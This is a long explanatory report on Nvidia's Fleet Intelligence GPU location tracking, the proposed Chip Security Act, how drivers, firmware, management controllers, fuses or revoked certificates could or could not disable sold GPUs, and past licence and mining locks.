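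This gap in the documentation matters because inspectors will eventually read the inventory reports that customers can download. Each report carries Nvidia's digital signature, which shows that it came from Nvidia's service and hasn't been edited since. But if the location in the report is a label that the customer typed, the signature doesn't show that the chips are actually there.

Measuring the delay in a reply would locate only the server unless the GPU signed that reply. The attestation in Fleet Intelligence involves a GPU signature, but Nvidia describes it as a check on the chip's integrity and does not say that it times the exchange.

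### From an option to a requirement

When reports of Nvidia's location feature appeared in December 2025, the company had shown it only in private. A spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that Nvidia was building software to monitor the "health and inventory" of GPU fleets, but did not formally confirm that it could locate them (*Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*). Nvidia then announced an optional service that customers could install, which became generally available in May 2026.

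Nvidia moved toward requiring Fleet Intelligence in November. Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to register with it to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* (November 6). On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning non-US companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. Nvidia says the requirement is meant to let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites in person after delivery.

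Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Hendrix reports that senators questioned him about smuggled chips and about sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, Bloomberg's reporters described the new measures as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

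Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence now covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is a small share of the chips in use. Nvidia says its own cloud operation alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The company did not say how many of the GPUs covered by Fleet Intelligence are new enough for attestation, or how many are outside the US.

Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia's announcement gave no start date, did not list the chip models covered, and did not say what happens to a cloud company that refuses to comply. Nvidia also did not say whether BIS will see the data outside audits. These omissions make it hard to judge how strict the requirement is. If it applied only to new orders of Blackwell chips, for example, the many Hopper chips already abroad would be unaffected.

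The requirement came alongside new BIS rules on renting chips through remote access. The rules, issued in November, are meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia says it will apply the remote-access rules worldwide. Fleet Intelligence can help show that a chip is still in Malaysia, but not who is renting it.

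### What would a required agent prove?

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia buys 10,000 Blackwell GPUs and secretly sends 3,000 of them to Shenzhen.

The company's simplest option would be to leave the agent off the 3,000 chips. Nvidia's sales records would then list 10,000 chips, and Fleet Intelligence would list 7,000. An auditor who compared the two lists could ask where the other 3,000 were. The company could not account for them with empty boxes or dummy servers, because neither can sign an attestation.

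The company might instead install the agent in Shenzhen and label the machines as being in Malaysia. Attestation would probably succeed, since the chips are genuine and run Nvidia's firmware. The network address might reveal their real location, but the company could hide it behind a proxy in Malaysia. If Nvidia used a server near the claimed location to time the machines' signed replies, the long delay would look suspicious. Without such a test, the false label might go unnoticed until someone visited the site.

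A company could instead enroll all 10,000 chips in Malaysia, pass an audit and then ship the 3,000. The auditor could still see that 3,000 GPUs had disappeared, and roughly when, because the service records the time of its last contact with each machine. According to Nvidia's *Get inventory report*, the inventory also includes the time each machine was first enrolled and the time anyone removed it. Machines that a customer deletes from the list remain in the report.

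None of this proves smuggling, since owners also retire machines, sell them legally, and move them onto isolated networks. For isolated sites, the agent has an offline mode that writes its data to files. An owner could give those files to an inspector, but they are weaker evidence than a live exchange with Nvidia's service because the owner has them first. The records are most useful for deciding which sites to inspect.

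The larger weakness is that the requirement applies only to some customers, such as neoclouds. A smuggler can avoid it by buying servers from a reseller, or by setting up a company that claims to need them for its own research. Nobody would expect those servers to run the agent, so its absence would not alert anyone. Nvidia could partly fix this by requiring every foreign buyer to run the agent, but chips that change owners several times would still be difficult to track.

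Because the agent cannot disable a GPU, enforcement also has to happen outside the chip. Nvidia can only apply commercial pressure to a company that refuses, such as by withholding new chips or partner status. That should work well on companies that want to keep buying. Richard Rudometkin, a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. A front company set up to make one large purchase does not have that reason to cooperate.

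The tool mainly makes it easier to clear honest customers of suspicion. If most neoclouds enroll, investigators can focus on those that don't and on chips that have stopped reporting.

### Trackers hidden in shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US officials had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of servers that they thought were likely to be diverted to China. Its unnamed sources said the shipments included Dell and Super Micro servers with Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

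These trackers were not part of the GPU's electronics and did not change its firmware. A buyer who found one could throw it away. A separate tracker can carry its own battery and radio, so it can report while the server is switched off in a truck or a warehouse, when Fleet Intelligence provides no information.

Hiding trackers in shipments suits investigations of particular suspects better than routine monitoring, because someone has to choose the shipment, hide the device and follow it, and the battery eventually runs out. It also works less well once smugglers know to look for trackers. But the report shows that a Chinese buyer could find a real American tracker in a server, and that would not be evidence of a backdoor in the GPU.

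### What would the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks from a company's policy into a legal duty. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines its central term, "chip security mechanism", broadly, as a security mechanism enabled by software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background who did not research the bill deeply, counts about four options, any one of which would be enough. The Commerce Department would choose among them.

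Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: facility inspections, company attestations, and location signals based on pings. A company attestation is a statement from the company, not the cryptographic attestation that a GPU produces. Only the ping option would require the GPU to report anything. If Commerce chose inspections, the law could take full effect without any change to Nvidia's code.

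Commerce would have one year from the day the bill became law to impose the requirement. From then on, any covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country would need a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether it had been illegally diverted. The original bill of May 2025 set shorter deadlines, and Rehman suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", and Commerce must rely on techniques that are feasible and appropriate on the day of enactment. A method that became feasible six months later would apparently not count toward this first requirement.

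Rehman's main objection is to the bill's "periodic" inspections. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can prepare, so Rehman wants visits at random or with very little notice, as in nuclear inspections. The objection is a good one, although the problem is slightly different for chips because a smuggler has to hide that equipment is missing. With advance notice, the company could borrow servers or set up replicas like those in the Super Micro indictment.

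The duty that Rehman quotes is only to verify whether a chip has been diverted. It does not require a manufacturer to add a "kill switch" that disables the chip, or geofencing that stops it from running outside an approved area. A ping-based mechanism could report that a GPU was in Shenzhen while the GPU kept running. Representative Bill Foster's separate proposal for operating licences would go further.

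Commerce might accept Fleet Intelligence as partly satisfying the act, because it is a software mechanism and Nvidia designed its reports with BIS audits in mind. The verification would be harder to defend as "reliable" if the location came from a customer's label, or if the chip was an H100 with no attestation in the service. It would be much easier to defend if it used timed, signed replies.

### Does the industry think it can be done?

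Because of the phrase about feasible techniques, the dispute between chipmakers and the bill's supporters could affect which method Commerce chooses. If Commerce accepted that location pings were infeasible, it would have grounds to choose inspections or company statements instead.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". When lawmakers introduced the bill, they said the technology already existed.

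Foster, who cosponsors the act, says Nvidia's engineers privately agreed with the lawmakers. In a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, relayed by Newsroom America, he said the company's representatives responded in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Foster has an obvious interest in the bill's success, so his word alone is not conclusive.

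Researchers have demonstrated signed location replies on H100s, and Nvidia has built a commercial service that attests Blackwell chips daily and reportedly estimates their location from latency. Given this, it is hard to argue that measuring a chip's location may be impossible.

The association has a stronger case for calling the method "untested". Public experiments have used small numbers of cooperative machines, but the act needs a method that works across many thousands of chips, including some whose owners are trying to defeat it. The two statements can both be true, since Nvidia's engineers could easily have meant that they can write the firmware, and the association that nobody has shown the whole system catching smugglers. Commerce would learn more than it can from either statement by having independent testers try to pass off GPUs in one country as GPUs in another.

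### Where does the bill stand?

Supporters have tried to pass the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for inclusion.

On December 3, 2026, the day of Huang's testimony, Senator Tim Scott signaled his support for a group of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach three export-control bills to the defense bill, and the last approval needed was from Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The best known of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to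 China for at least 18 months.

The final defense bill will very likely include the Chip Security Act, but as of December 4 congressional leaders had not released the text. The Act's deadlines and list of accepted mechanisms could still differ from the March version. Both chambers must pass the bill and the president must sign it before any of its chip rules become law.

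## Could existing firmware, drivers or management controllers shut a GPU down?

Fleet Intelligence could show that a GPU had ended up in Shenzhen, but it could not switch the GPU off. Several other parts of the server could stop or slow the chip. A remote shutdown also needs a trigger, authorization, and a way to work even if the owner resists. Most of these parts lack at least one of the three.

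### A driver that refuses to start the chip

A Hopper or Blackwell GPU does no useful work until the driver sends the FSP the message that starts the GSP's firmware. A driver that never sent this message would leave the GPU powered but idle. Nvidia could write a driver that withheld it after a certain date or when it found a particular serial number, and neither trigger would need a network connection.

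A shutdown check in the driver would be the easiest to write and the easiest to undo. The kernel driver's source code is public, so the owner could delete the check and recompile the driver. Nvidia could instead put the check in its closed-source CUDA software, which would be harder to edit, but the owner could still go back to the last version without it.

Changing drivers does not free the owner from Nvidia's firmware. Nouveau, an independent open-source driver, can load the same GSP files, according to Phoronix. Owners who use Nvidia's open kernel modules can't turn the GSP firmware off either, because the modules rely on it, according to a reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *rpcRmApiFree_GSP*. Blackwell chips work only with the open modules, so their owners have no documented way to avoid the firmware.

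### Firmware that slows or halts the chip

The GPU's own firmware is a better place for a shutdown function because the owner can't read or edit it. GPUs already slow down when they get too hot, and firmware could slow them for other reasons, such as the number of hours they had run, without new hardware.

Firmware could also stop responding to the driver. Tianxiang's question began with an error in which the driver sent the GSP a request and timed out waiting for a reply. That was a fault, not a deliberate shutdown, but it shows how much the driver depends on the GSP.

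Restarting the server would clear a simple halt, so a lasting one would need a stored setting. GPUs can store one. Gu and colleagues explain that the setting for confidential computing, for example, can be stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset.

An outsider has no known way to order a GPU to shut down. The owner can lower the GPU's speed or power through the driver and raise it again later. Nvidia documents no command that it could send to the firmware of a GPU it has sold, and no function that halts the chip until the company gives permission. If the firmware had such a function hidden in it, the owner's main defense would be to install an older version without it, if one existed.

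### Disabling code in a later update

Nvidia does not need a hidden shutdown function in current firmware if it can add one in a later update. Its signature is as valid on code that stops the chip as it is on a security fix.

New firmware can reach a GPU in two ways. The GSP's firmware arrives with each driver update. The VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware, comes in a separate package for the whole GPU tray, which holds the server's GPUs and the switches connecting them.

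Both kinds of update require the owner's involvement. Firmware for Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX B200 server, for example, does not download automatically (Nvidia, 2025). Someone has to download the package from Nvidia's support portal, stop all work on the GPUs, and send the package to the management controller, which requires a password. The new GPU tray firmware takes effect only after a power cycle.

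These steps give the owner several chances to refuse an update, but little help in deciding whether to. Suppose an update released in March contained code to halt the GPU on September 1. An operator who tested it on a few servers in March would find nothing wrong and would probably install it everywhere, which might not take long because Nvidia's update tool can handle many servers in parallel. The code would then halt every GPU on September 1 without needing a network connection.

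On the DGX B200, an operator must update the entire GPU tray at once, so anyone who wants a fix for the switches must also accept the new GPU firmware.

Operators could try to undo a harmful update by reinstalling the previous version. Nvidia's guide for the B200 server includes a procedure for forcing a downgrade. On the newer DGX B300, the management controller normally accepts only newer versions of the server's firmware, but an administrator can override this, according to Nvidia's *Redfish APIs Support*. The manufacturer could prevent a downgrade by using the same update to raise the minimum firmware version the chip accepts. The new firmware could also be incompatible with the old. This has already happened by accident on the B200, where some older versions of the VBIOS store data differently from newer ones and can't update to them directly, so operators have to install an intermediate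 version first.

Firmware updates can also break hardware accidentally. Nvidia warns that a heavy workload during an update can leave a component unusable. This is good evidence that a firmware update could cause a remote shutdown, although the accidental failure is not itself one.

### Cutting the power through the management controller

The management controller already has documented commands for turning a server off. On the DGX B300, an administrator can send one command over the network to request an operating system shutdown, or another to cut the power regardless of how the operating system responds. A third command turns the server back on.

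The controller can also slow GPUs down. In Nvidia's sample readings for the B300, an administrator can limit each GPU to between 200 and 1,000 watts, and the default is 700. The GPU in the example was drawing only 64 watts, presumably because it was idle, so a 200-watt limit would leave some power for calculations, slowing a training run without stopping it. Large operators can apply such limits to many machines at once with Nvidia's power-management software, which works through the same controllers, according to Nvidia's *Redfish API*.

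The server generally has to be running for an administrator to install GPU firmware through the controller. On Dell's servers, the GPU board disappears from the controller's inventory when the power is off, and Dell says a firmware update can then fail.

All of these commands need the administrator's password, which neither Nvidia nor a government would normally have. An outsider could steal the password or exploit a flaw in the controller, but an owner who suspected this could unplug the controller from the network. The owner could still manage the server through an internal connection between the controller and the host, which Nvidia's documentation describes.

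The owner could then turn the server back on. Cutting the power does not damage the GPUs, so a smuggler who could not regain control of the server might be able to move them to another one. The management controller is therefore a convenient way to stop a server if its owner agrees or has been careless, but it can't keep a GPU off for long if the owner is determined to use it.

### Permanent changes to fuses

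If a fuse shut the chip down, the owner couldn't turn it back on, because nobody can reset a fuse. Nvidia already has a way to change fuses in GPUs that have left the factory. An Nvidia advisory describes a repair for certain Hopper chips with faulty memory. Before a customer returns a GPU as defective, diagnostic software sets fuses that permanently turn off the faulty memory channels. The GPU can then be used again, and the customer may not need a replacement.

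This is the closest documented case to permanently disabling part of a GPU by software. But it turns off only a part that has already failed, so that the rest of the chip can stay in use. The advisory mentions no way to start the process remotely, and there is no public evidence that Nvidia's chips contain a fuse for disabling a whole working GPU after sale. A mistake with such a fuse could also destroy good hardware, and no update could repair it.

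The repair also changed the measurements that the GPU reports during attestation. Drivers older than version 550.127.05 did not recognize the new values, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation even though it was working normally. An owner who kept old measurements might be able to detect some other fuse changes by comparing them with new ones.

### Withdrawing updates and support

Nvidia could also stop giving a customer updates and technical help. It could do this on its own, without any code in the chip, but the customer's GPUs would keep working with the firmware and drivers the customer already has.

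A customer whom Nvidia had cut off from updates might still be able to install a genuine one that somebody else had downloaded, because the GPU checks who signed its firmware but not who delivered it or who owns the chip. Some of the files are easy to get, since Nvidia has placed GSP firmware in the public collection that Linux distributions use.

If Nvidia withdrew support from a customer, the customer would lose help with faults and official replacements for broken parts. Nvidia could also drop support for a whole generation of chips, which would leave no new drivers for that customer to copy. New AI software would eventually need a newer driver, so the old chips would become less useful over several years. Both measures would do very little to help a government stop a smuggled cluster within a month.

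### Why a revoked certificate does not stop a GPU

Nvidia can revoke a GPU's identity certificate without the owner's permission or any access to the machine. Revocation doesn't shut the GPU down, because it changes Nvidia's records and not the chip.

The software that checks an attestation looks up the certificate in an online service, which Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the software can then label the certificate as valid, expired, invalid or revoked. Nvidia does not send the GPU a command to stop.

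Someone then has to act on the result. If a certificate has been revoked, Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement, but a smuggler can ignore this advice. In confidential computing, the user decides after the check whether to set the GPU to a "ready" state for work, as Gu and colleagues describe. Careful users will refuse if the check fails, but an owner running their own job can turn off confidential computing and skip the check.

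A GPU whose certificates Nvidia has revoked can't pass attestation, but it can still run computations. Revocation can seriously hurt a cloud company. For example, a hospital that rents GPUs to analyze patient records may insist on a successful attestation, so the cloud company would lose the hospital as a customer. A company training its own model on smuggled chips wouldn't have this problem, because it has no customer who requires attestation.

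Nvidia can also revoke the certificates behind its reference values for a particular driver or VBIOS version. According to its guide, that version is then no longer usable and the user must switch to another. This applies to attestation; a revoked driver can still start the GPU. But customers' attestation checks may begin to fail, which puts pressure on cloud companies to replace old software they would prefer to keep.

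Air-gapped sites can't reach the online service, so the standard check fails there even if the certificate is valid. Nvidia offers these sites Trust Outpost, which keeps the certificate statuses and reference values on the premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says access requires an agreement with the company. Presumably an isolated site would learn of a revocation only when someone brought in new data.

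### The control points compared

The table shows how close each method comes to shutting a GPU down in today's products. "Reversible" means that the owner, or in some cases Nvidia, can restore the GPU's previous state.

| Control point | What it can do | Who can use it today | Needs a network? | Reversible? | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Leave the GPU idle | The owner; Nvidia only through a new release | No | Yes | The owner edits the driver or keeps an old one |
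| Installed GPU firmware | Lower speed and power; in principle, halt the chip | The owner, for ordinary settings | No | Usually, by restarting or changing version | No known function halts the chip on an outsider's order |
| Signed update | Add disabling code later | Nvidia signs it, but the owner must install it | Only for the download, and a disk would also work | Often, unless the update blocks older versions | The owner declines the update |
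| Management controller | Cut server power; limit GPU power; install signed firmware | Anyone with the administrator's password | Yes, unless the command comes from the server itself | Yes | The owner isolates the controller or changes the password |
| Fuses | Turn off faulty memory permanently; in principle, more | Whoever runs the repair diagnostics | No remote method is documented | No | No known fuse disables a whole working GPU after sale |
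| Withdrawn support | End help and new fixes | Nvidia | No | Yes, by Nvidia | Existing software keeps working |
| Revoked certificate | Make attestation fail | Nvidia | Yes, or newly delivered data | Only by Nvidia | The owner ignores the result |

Nvidia can use only the last two without the owner's help, and neither stops the GPU from computing. The management controller can stop the server immediately, but someone other than Nvidia holds the password. A signed update is the most serious possibility because it could put disabling code where the owner can't edit it, but the owner would have to install the update first.

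### A cloud company that stays connected

A hypothetical cloud company runs 1,000 DGX B200 servers, which contain 8,000 GPUs. It installs Nvidia's updates every three months, and its engineers access the management controllers remotely.

If Nvidia decided to disable these GPUs, the most effective method would be a signed update with a delayed trigger. The company's own engineers would install it, and since they update regularly, most of the GPUs would probably have the code within about three months. The shutdown could then happen on a set date. A network message could also trigger it, if the firmware could receive the message through the driver.

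The company's engineers would immediately notice thousands of GPUs failing together and would probably suspect the latest update. If the chips still accepted the previous version, the company might have them running again within days. If the update had raised the minimum version the chips accept or set a fuse, the company might need new GPUs.

Someone who obtained the passwords for the management controllers could turn off all 1,000 servers in minutes, much faster and without Nvidia's help. But the company could disconnect the management network, change the passwords and restart the machines, so the shutdown might last hours rather than months.

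Revoking the certificates would hurt this company too, even though its GPUs would keep working. Customers who required attestation would leave, and others might ask why Nvidia no longer vouched for the chips. For this company, the commercial pressure could be nearly as effective as a technical shutdown.

### An isolated site with frozen firmware

Now suppose a military laboratory has the same servers in an air-gapped building. It tested one set of drivers and firmware when the servers arrived and has installed nothing since. Its management controllers are on an internal network with no outside connection.

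Without a break-in or help from someone inside the laboratory, nobody outside can send a command to the controllers or get any other new instruction to the GPUs. Nvidia can sign an update that disables the GPUs, but the laboratory will not install it. If Nvidia revokes the certificates, the laboratory will not hear about it, and has no need to care because it has already given up support.

So only something already in the chips when the laboratory froze its software could shut them down. A commenter on security expert Bruce Schneier's post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) made a similar point, writing that if a site blocks remote connections, a control of this kind must either do nothing or disable the chip entirely.

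A timer in the firmware or driver could trigger a shutdown. Feedbagel's *NVIDIA GPU Driver Issue*, a summary of a user's bug report, describes a fault that shows how this could look from the outside. On B200 servers with one version of Nvidia's driver, the company's standard management tool froze after about 66 days and 12 hours of continuous running. This appears to have been an ordinary bug, and restarting the server cleared it. But the failure was triggered by elapsed time, not by a command, so an air gap would not have prevented it.

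A deliberate timer would have to survive a restart, or the laboratory could defeat it by rebooting every two months. It would also need a clock that the laboratory couldn't set back, unlike the host computer's. A more reliable timer would record the chip's total hours of use in permanent memory and stop the GPU after, say, 20,000 hours, which is a little over two years of constant use.

A chip could also be designed to stop unless it received a new signed permission every few months, which the laboratory would have to bring in from outside. Another of Schneier's readers suggested that this kind of "stay alive" signal could work where a kill command would not, but added that it would be very obvious. It would be harder to hide than a one-time timer, because the laboratory would discover the requirement by the time the first permission expired.

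The trigger could also be in a file that the laboratory brought in, since an isolated site still needs data. One reader imagined firmware that would shut the GPU down when it recognized certain training data. The code that recognized the data would already have to be in the chip, so the laboratory would be safe from this only if its original firmware contained no such code. It can't check that by reading the firmware.

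Freezing the software therefore protects the laboratory from anything Nvidia decides to do later, but not from anything Nvidia did before delivery. Replacement parts are a smaller weakness. A new GPU tray may arrive with newer firmware, and the laboratory would have to decide whether to trust it.

### What Nvidia could do and what it has done

Nvidia is technically able to ship code that disables its GPUs. Most companies whose devices run only firmware signed by the company could do the same to their own devices.

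No known current product contains code that lets Nvidia shut down a GPU remotely. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location*, quotes Nvidia as saying that its GPUs have no feature that lets the company or a remote actor disable them. The documented controls are consistent with this. The management controller can cut the power, but it is part of the server, and the owner controls it. However, Nvidia was describing existing features and did not deny that it could add a shutdown feature in an update. Outsiders also can't fully confirm the statement while the firmware stays closed.

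Nvidia compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Even without a built-in switch, Nvidia could add a remote shutdown function through a firmware update, and the customer might not notice. Customers can avoid this by refusing updates, but then they also miss fixes for any faults in the firmware.

Some of those problems are already known for GPUs. A site that stayed on the faulty B200 driver would have to restart its servers every two months. At a site that stayed on an early Hopper driver, repaired GPUs would fail attestation. Security flaws would also remain open, which matters less behind an air gap than on a cloud server that strangers can rent. A laboratory that runs the same few programs for years might accept these problems. A cloud company could refuse a suspicious update for a few weeks, but refusing every update for the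 life of the chips would be much harder.

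## Can licences and vendor locks disable hardware that has been sold?

Nvidia already slows down some data-center GPUs when their owners have no valid licence. It does this openly, through software that customers install, and only for certain uses. Intel has sold server processors with features that stayed off until the buyer paid for them. In 2021, Nvidia began to limit how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, and the owners had a strong financial reason to try to get around the limit.

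### When a virtual GPU has no licence

Cloud companies often divide a server into virtual machines, simulated computers that each run their own operating system. Nvidia's virtual GPU (vGPU) software lets several virtual machines share one physical GPU, and customers need a licence to use the software.

A virtual machine requests a licence from a licence server when it starts, and normally keeps it until it shuts down. If it can't get one, its virtual GPU runs at full speed for 20 minutes. Computing performance then drops to "an idle level", according to Nvidia's *Licensing*, and stays there until the machine gets a valid licence. Nvidia does not give a figure for that level, but a training job would presumably make almost no progress.

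A virtual machine that starts without a licence slows down after 20 minutes, but one that already has a licence and then loses contact with the licence server can run normally for longer. The default is seven days if Nvidia hosts the server, and customers who run their own server can change it. Full speed returns as soon as the machine gets a licence.

Nvidia sets different limits for virtual desktops and graphics workstations, which Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* describes for release 16 of the software:

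| Time since start without a licence | Graphics | CUDA programs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 minutes | Full speed | Full speed |
| After 20 minutes | At most 15 frames per second | Slower |
| After 24 hours | At most 3 frames per second | Stop working |

After 24 hours, the software also restricts the GPU resources a virtual machine can reserve, so some applications fail to start or run properly.

A licence for these graphics products lasts one day by default, and the machine must then get a new one. An administrator can set the period to anything from 10 minutes to seven days, according to another edition of the guide.

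The system also works at air-gapped sites. A customer can load licences by hand onto a licence server that has no connection to Nvidia, or install a licence file directly on an isolated machine. According to Nvidia, files for a customer's own server have been valid for three years from download since version 3.4 of the licence system, so an isolated site has to bring in a new file at least every three years.

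Licence expiry dates work only if the clocks are right. A machine can't get a licence if its clock differs from the licence server's by more than 10 minutes. Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license* (2026) says this limit is meant to stop people from turning the clock back. The check is strongest when Nvidia hosts the server, because the customer then controls only one of the two clocks.

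Nvidia has therefore already built much of what an operating licence for AI chips would need, including expiry, renewal and a way to serve offline sites. But it built these features to collect fees from customers who choose to share GPUs.

### Why an unshared GPU keeps working

Companies that train large models usually give each job whole GPUs, which requires no vGPU licence. Nvidia says customers have to set up the licence system only if they use the vGPU drivers for computing. Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clouds, says the same in its documentation. Nothing enforces a licence for ordinary CUDA programs on a physical server or in a virtual machine that has a whole GPU to itself.

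Professional 3D graphics is an exception, because Nvidia's vGPU software requires a workstation licence for it even on an unshared GPU and slows the physical GPU down without one. Nvidia could probably extend this check, so the exemption for ordinary computing looks like a decision about what to charge for, not a technical limit. Owners could avoid such a check by keeping an older driver.

Nvidia enforces other licences mainly by contract. AI Enterprise, its paid collection of AI software, needs a licence for every GPU in the server that runs it. Nvidia says some H100 and H200 cards come with a five-year subscription. On a physical server, Nvidia enforces this licence only by contract. A customer whose subscription ends loses support and access to some downloads, but the GPU keeps computing. For some graphics uses whose licences Nvidia also enforces only by contract, its status tool shows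 the product as licensed even if the machine has never obtained a licence.

One line in Nvidia's documentation says AI Enterprise runs with or without a valid connection to a licence server, which seems to contradict all this. The line probably refers to the software collection as a whole. It may also be narrowly true of virtual GPUs, since software still runs on a GPU that has slowed to an idle level.

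Today's licensing could disrupt one way of selling access to Nvidia's chips, but it could not stop anyone from using them. Suppose a company in Shenzhen rents out shares of 1,000 smuggled H100s and Nvidia stops issuing it licences. If the company relies on Nvidia's server, its virtual GPUs would probably slow down within about a week. The company could then rent out whole GPUs or train its own model, with all 1,000 chips running at full speed.

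### Intel On Demand

Intel put its licence check in the processor. In 2021, it presented a scheme called Software Defined Silicon, which it later renamed Intel On Demand. According to TechSpot, owners of its fourth-generation Xeon server processors could pay to activate accelerators (circuits that speed up particular kinds of work) that were already in the chip when they bought it.

The licence was a file that Intel signed for one processor, so copying it to another would not work. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the processor itself checks the file, and the new feature becomes fully active after the server is turned off and on again. Editing the driver would not bypass the check, because the driver only delivers the file.

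Intel seems to have dropped On Demand. Its fifth-generation Xeons also had the feature, but the newer Xeon 6 processors do not, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reports that the company is discontinuing the program.

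On Demand probably ended because customers disliked it. Intel had tried something similar about 15 years earlier with the Upgrade Service, which sold activation codes for extra cache memory and other features on a single Pentium model. Reviewers attacked the idea and Intel soon dropped it. TechRadar points out that hardware buyers generally expect to use everything in a chip they have paid for. This objection is commercial, so the end of On Demand is not evidence that its cryptography was weak. It is also not good evidence that the cryptography was strong, because an owner who broke it would only have saved a fee.

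Intel On Demand shows that a manufacturer can sell data-center chips that each need cryptographic permission for some functions. GPUs already have similar building blocks in their device keys and signed firmware. But Intel withheld only optional features, and the processor otherwise worked normally, so a smuggler who never contacted Intel would still have had a useful Xeon.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

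Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by using computers to make huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. GPUs are very good at this work. Their guessing speed is called the hash rate and is usually given in millions of guesses per second (MH/s). In early 2021, a miner could make about $15 a day with one RTX 3090 gaming card, according to *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021). Professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, which left fewer for gamers.

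Nvidia responded with a limit later called Lite Hash Rate. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced it on February 18, 2021, a week before the RTX 3060, the first card with the limit, went on sale. The driver would recognize Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about 50%, according to the full announcement, which TechPowerUp (2021) reprinted. Nvidia also changed the card's hardware and start-up firmware to enforce the limit, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* explains.

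Nvidia itself undid the limit within weeks. In March it published a driver for software developers that lacked part of the limiting code, which raised the cards' speed from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but other websites already had copies. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* treats the episode as proof that a single weak point can defeat a software lock.

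Nvidia then revised the limit so that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 needed a newer driver and could not use the one from March, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. This protected the limit on new cards, but people with earlier cards that could run the March driver could still use it.

Outsiders bypassed the revised limit in stages. The mining software company NiceHash announced in August 2021 that it could restore 70% of a card's mining performance. On May 8, 2022, it reached 100% on most models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). One version of the RTX 3080 could then mine at almost 100 MH/s (Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*). The two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, had a third version of the limit.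 NiceHash restored 90% of their performance soon afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

The limit soon lost most of its purpose, because Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022. In October, Nvidia removed the limit in an ordinary driver update without mentioning it in the release notes (TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022)). When PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a related currency, the update raised its hash rate from 75 to more than 103 MH/s, but mining was still unprofitable (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

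The limit had some success. On most cards sold from mid-May 2021, at least part of it lasted almost a year, and Ethereum mining ended about four months after that. Nvidia wanted to make the cards less attractive to miners, and a card that mines at 70% of its full speed is a worse purchase for them.

A government trying to stop an AI project would need to do much more than slow the GPUs to 70% of full speed, because a training run that should take 70 days would still finish in 100.

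### How the three locks differ

| | Virtual GPU licence | Intel On Demand | Lite Hash Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Slows the GPU if there is no licence | Keeps extra features off until the owner has a licence | Always slows one kind of work |
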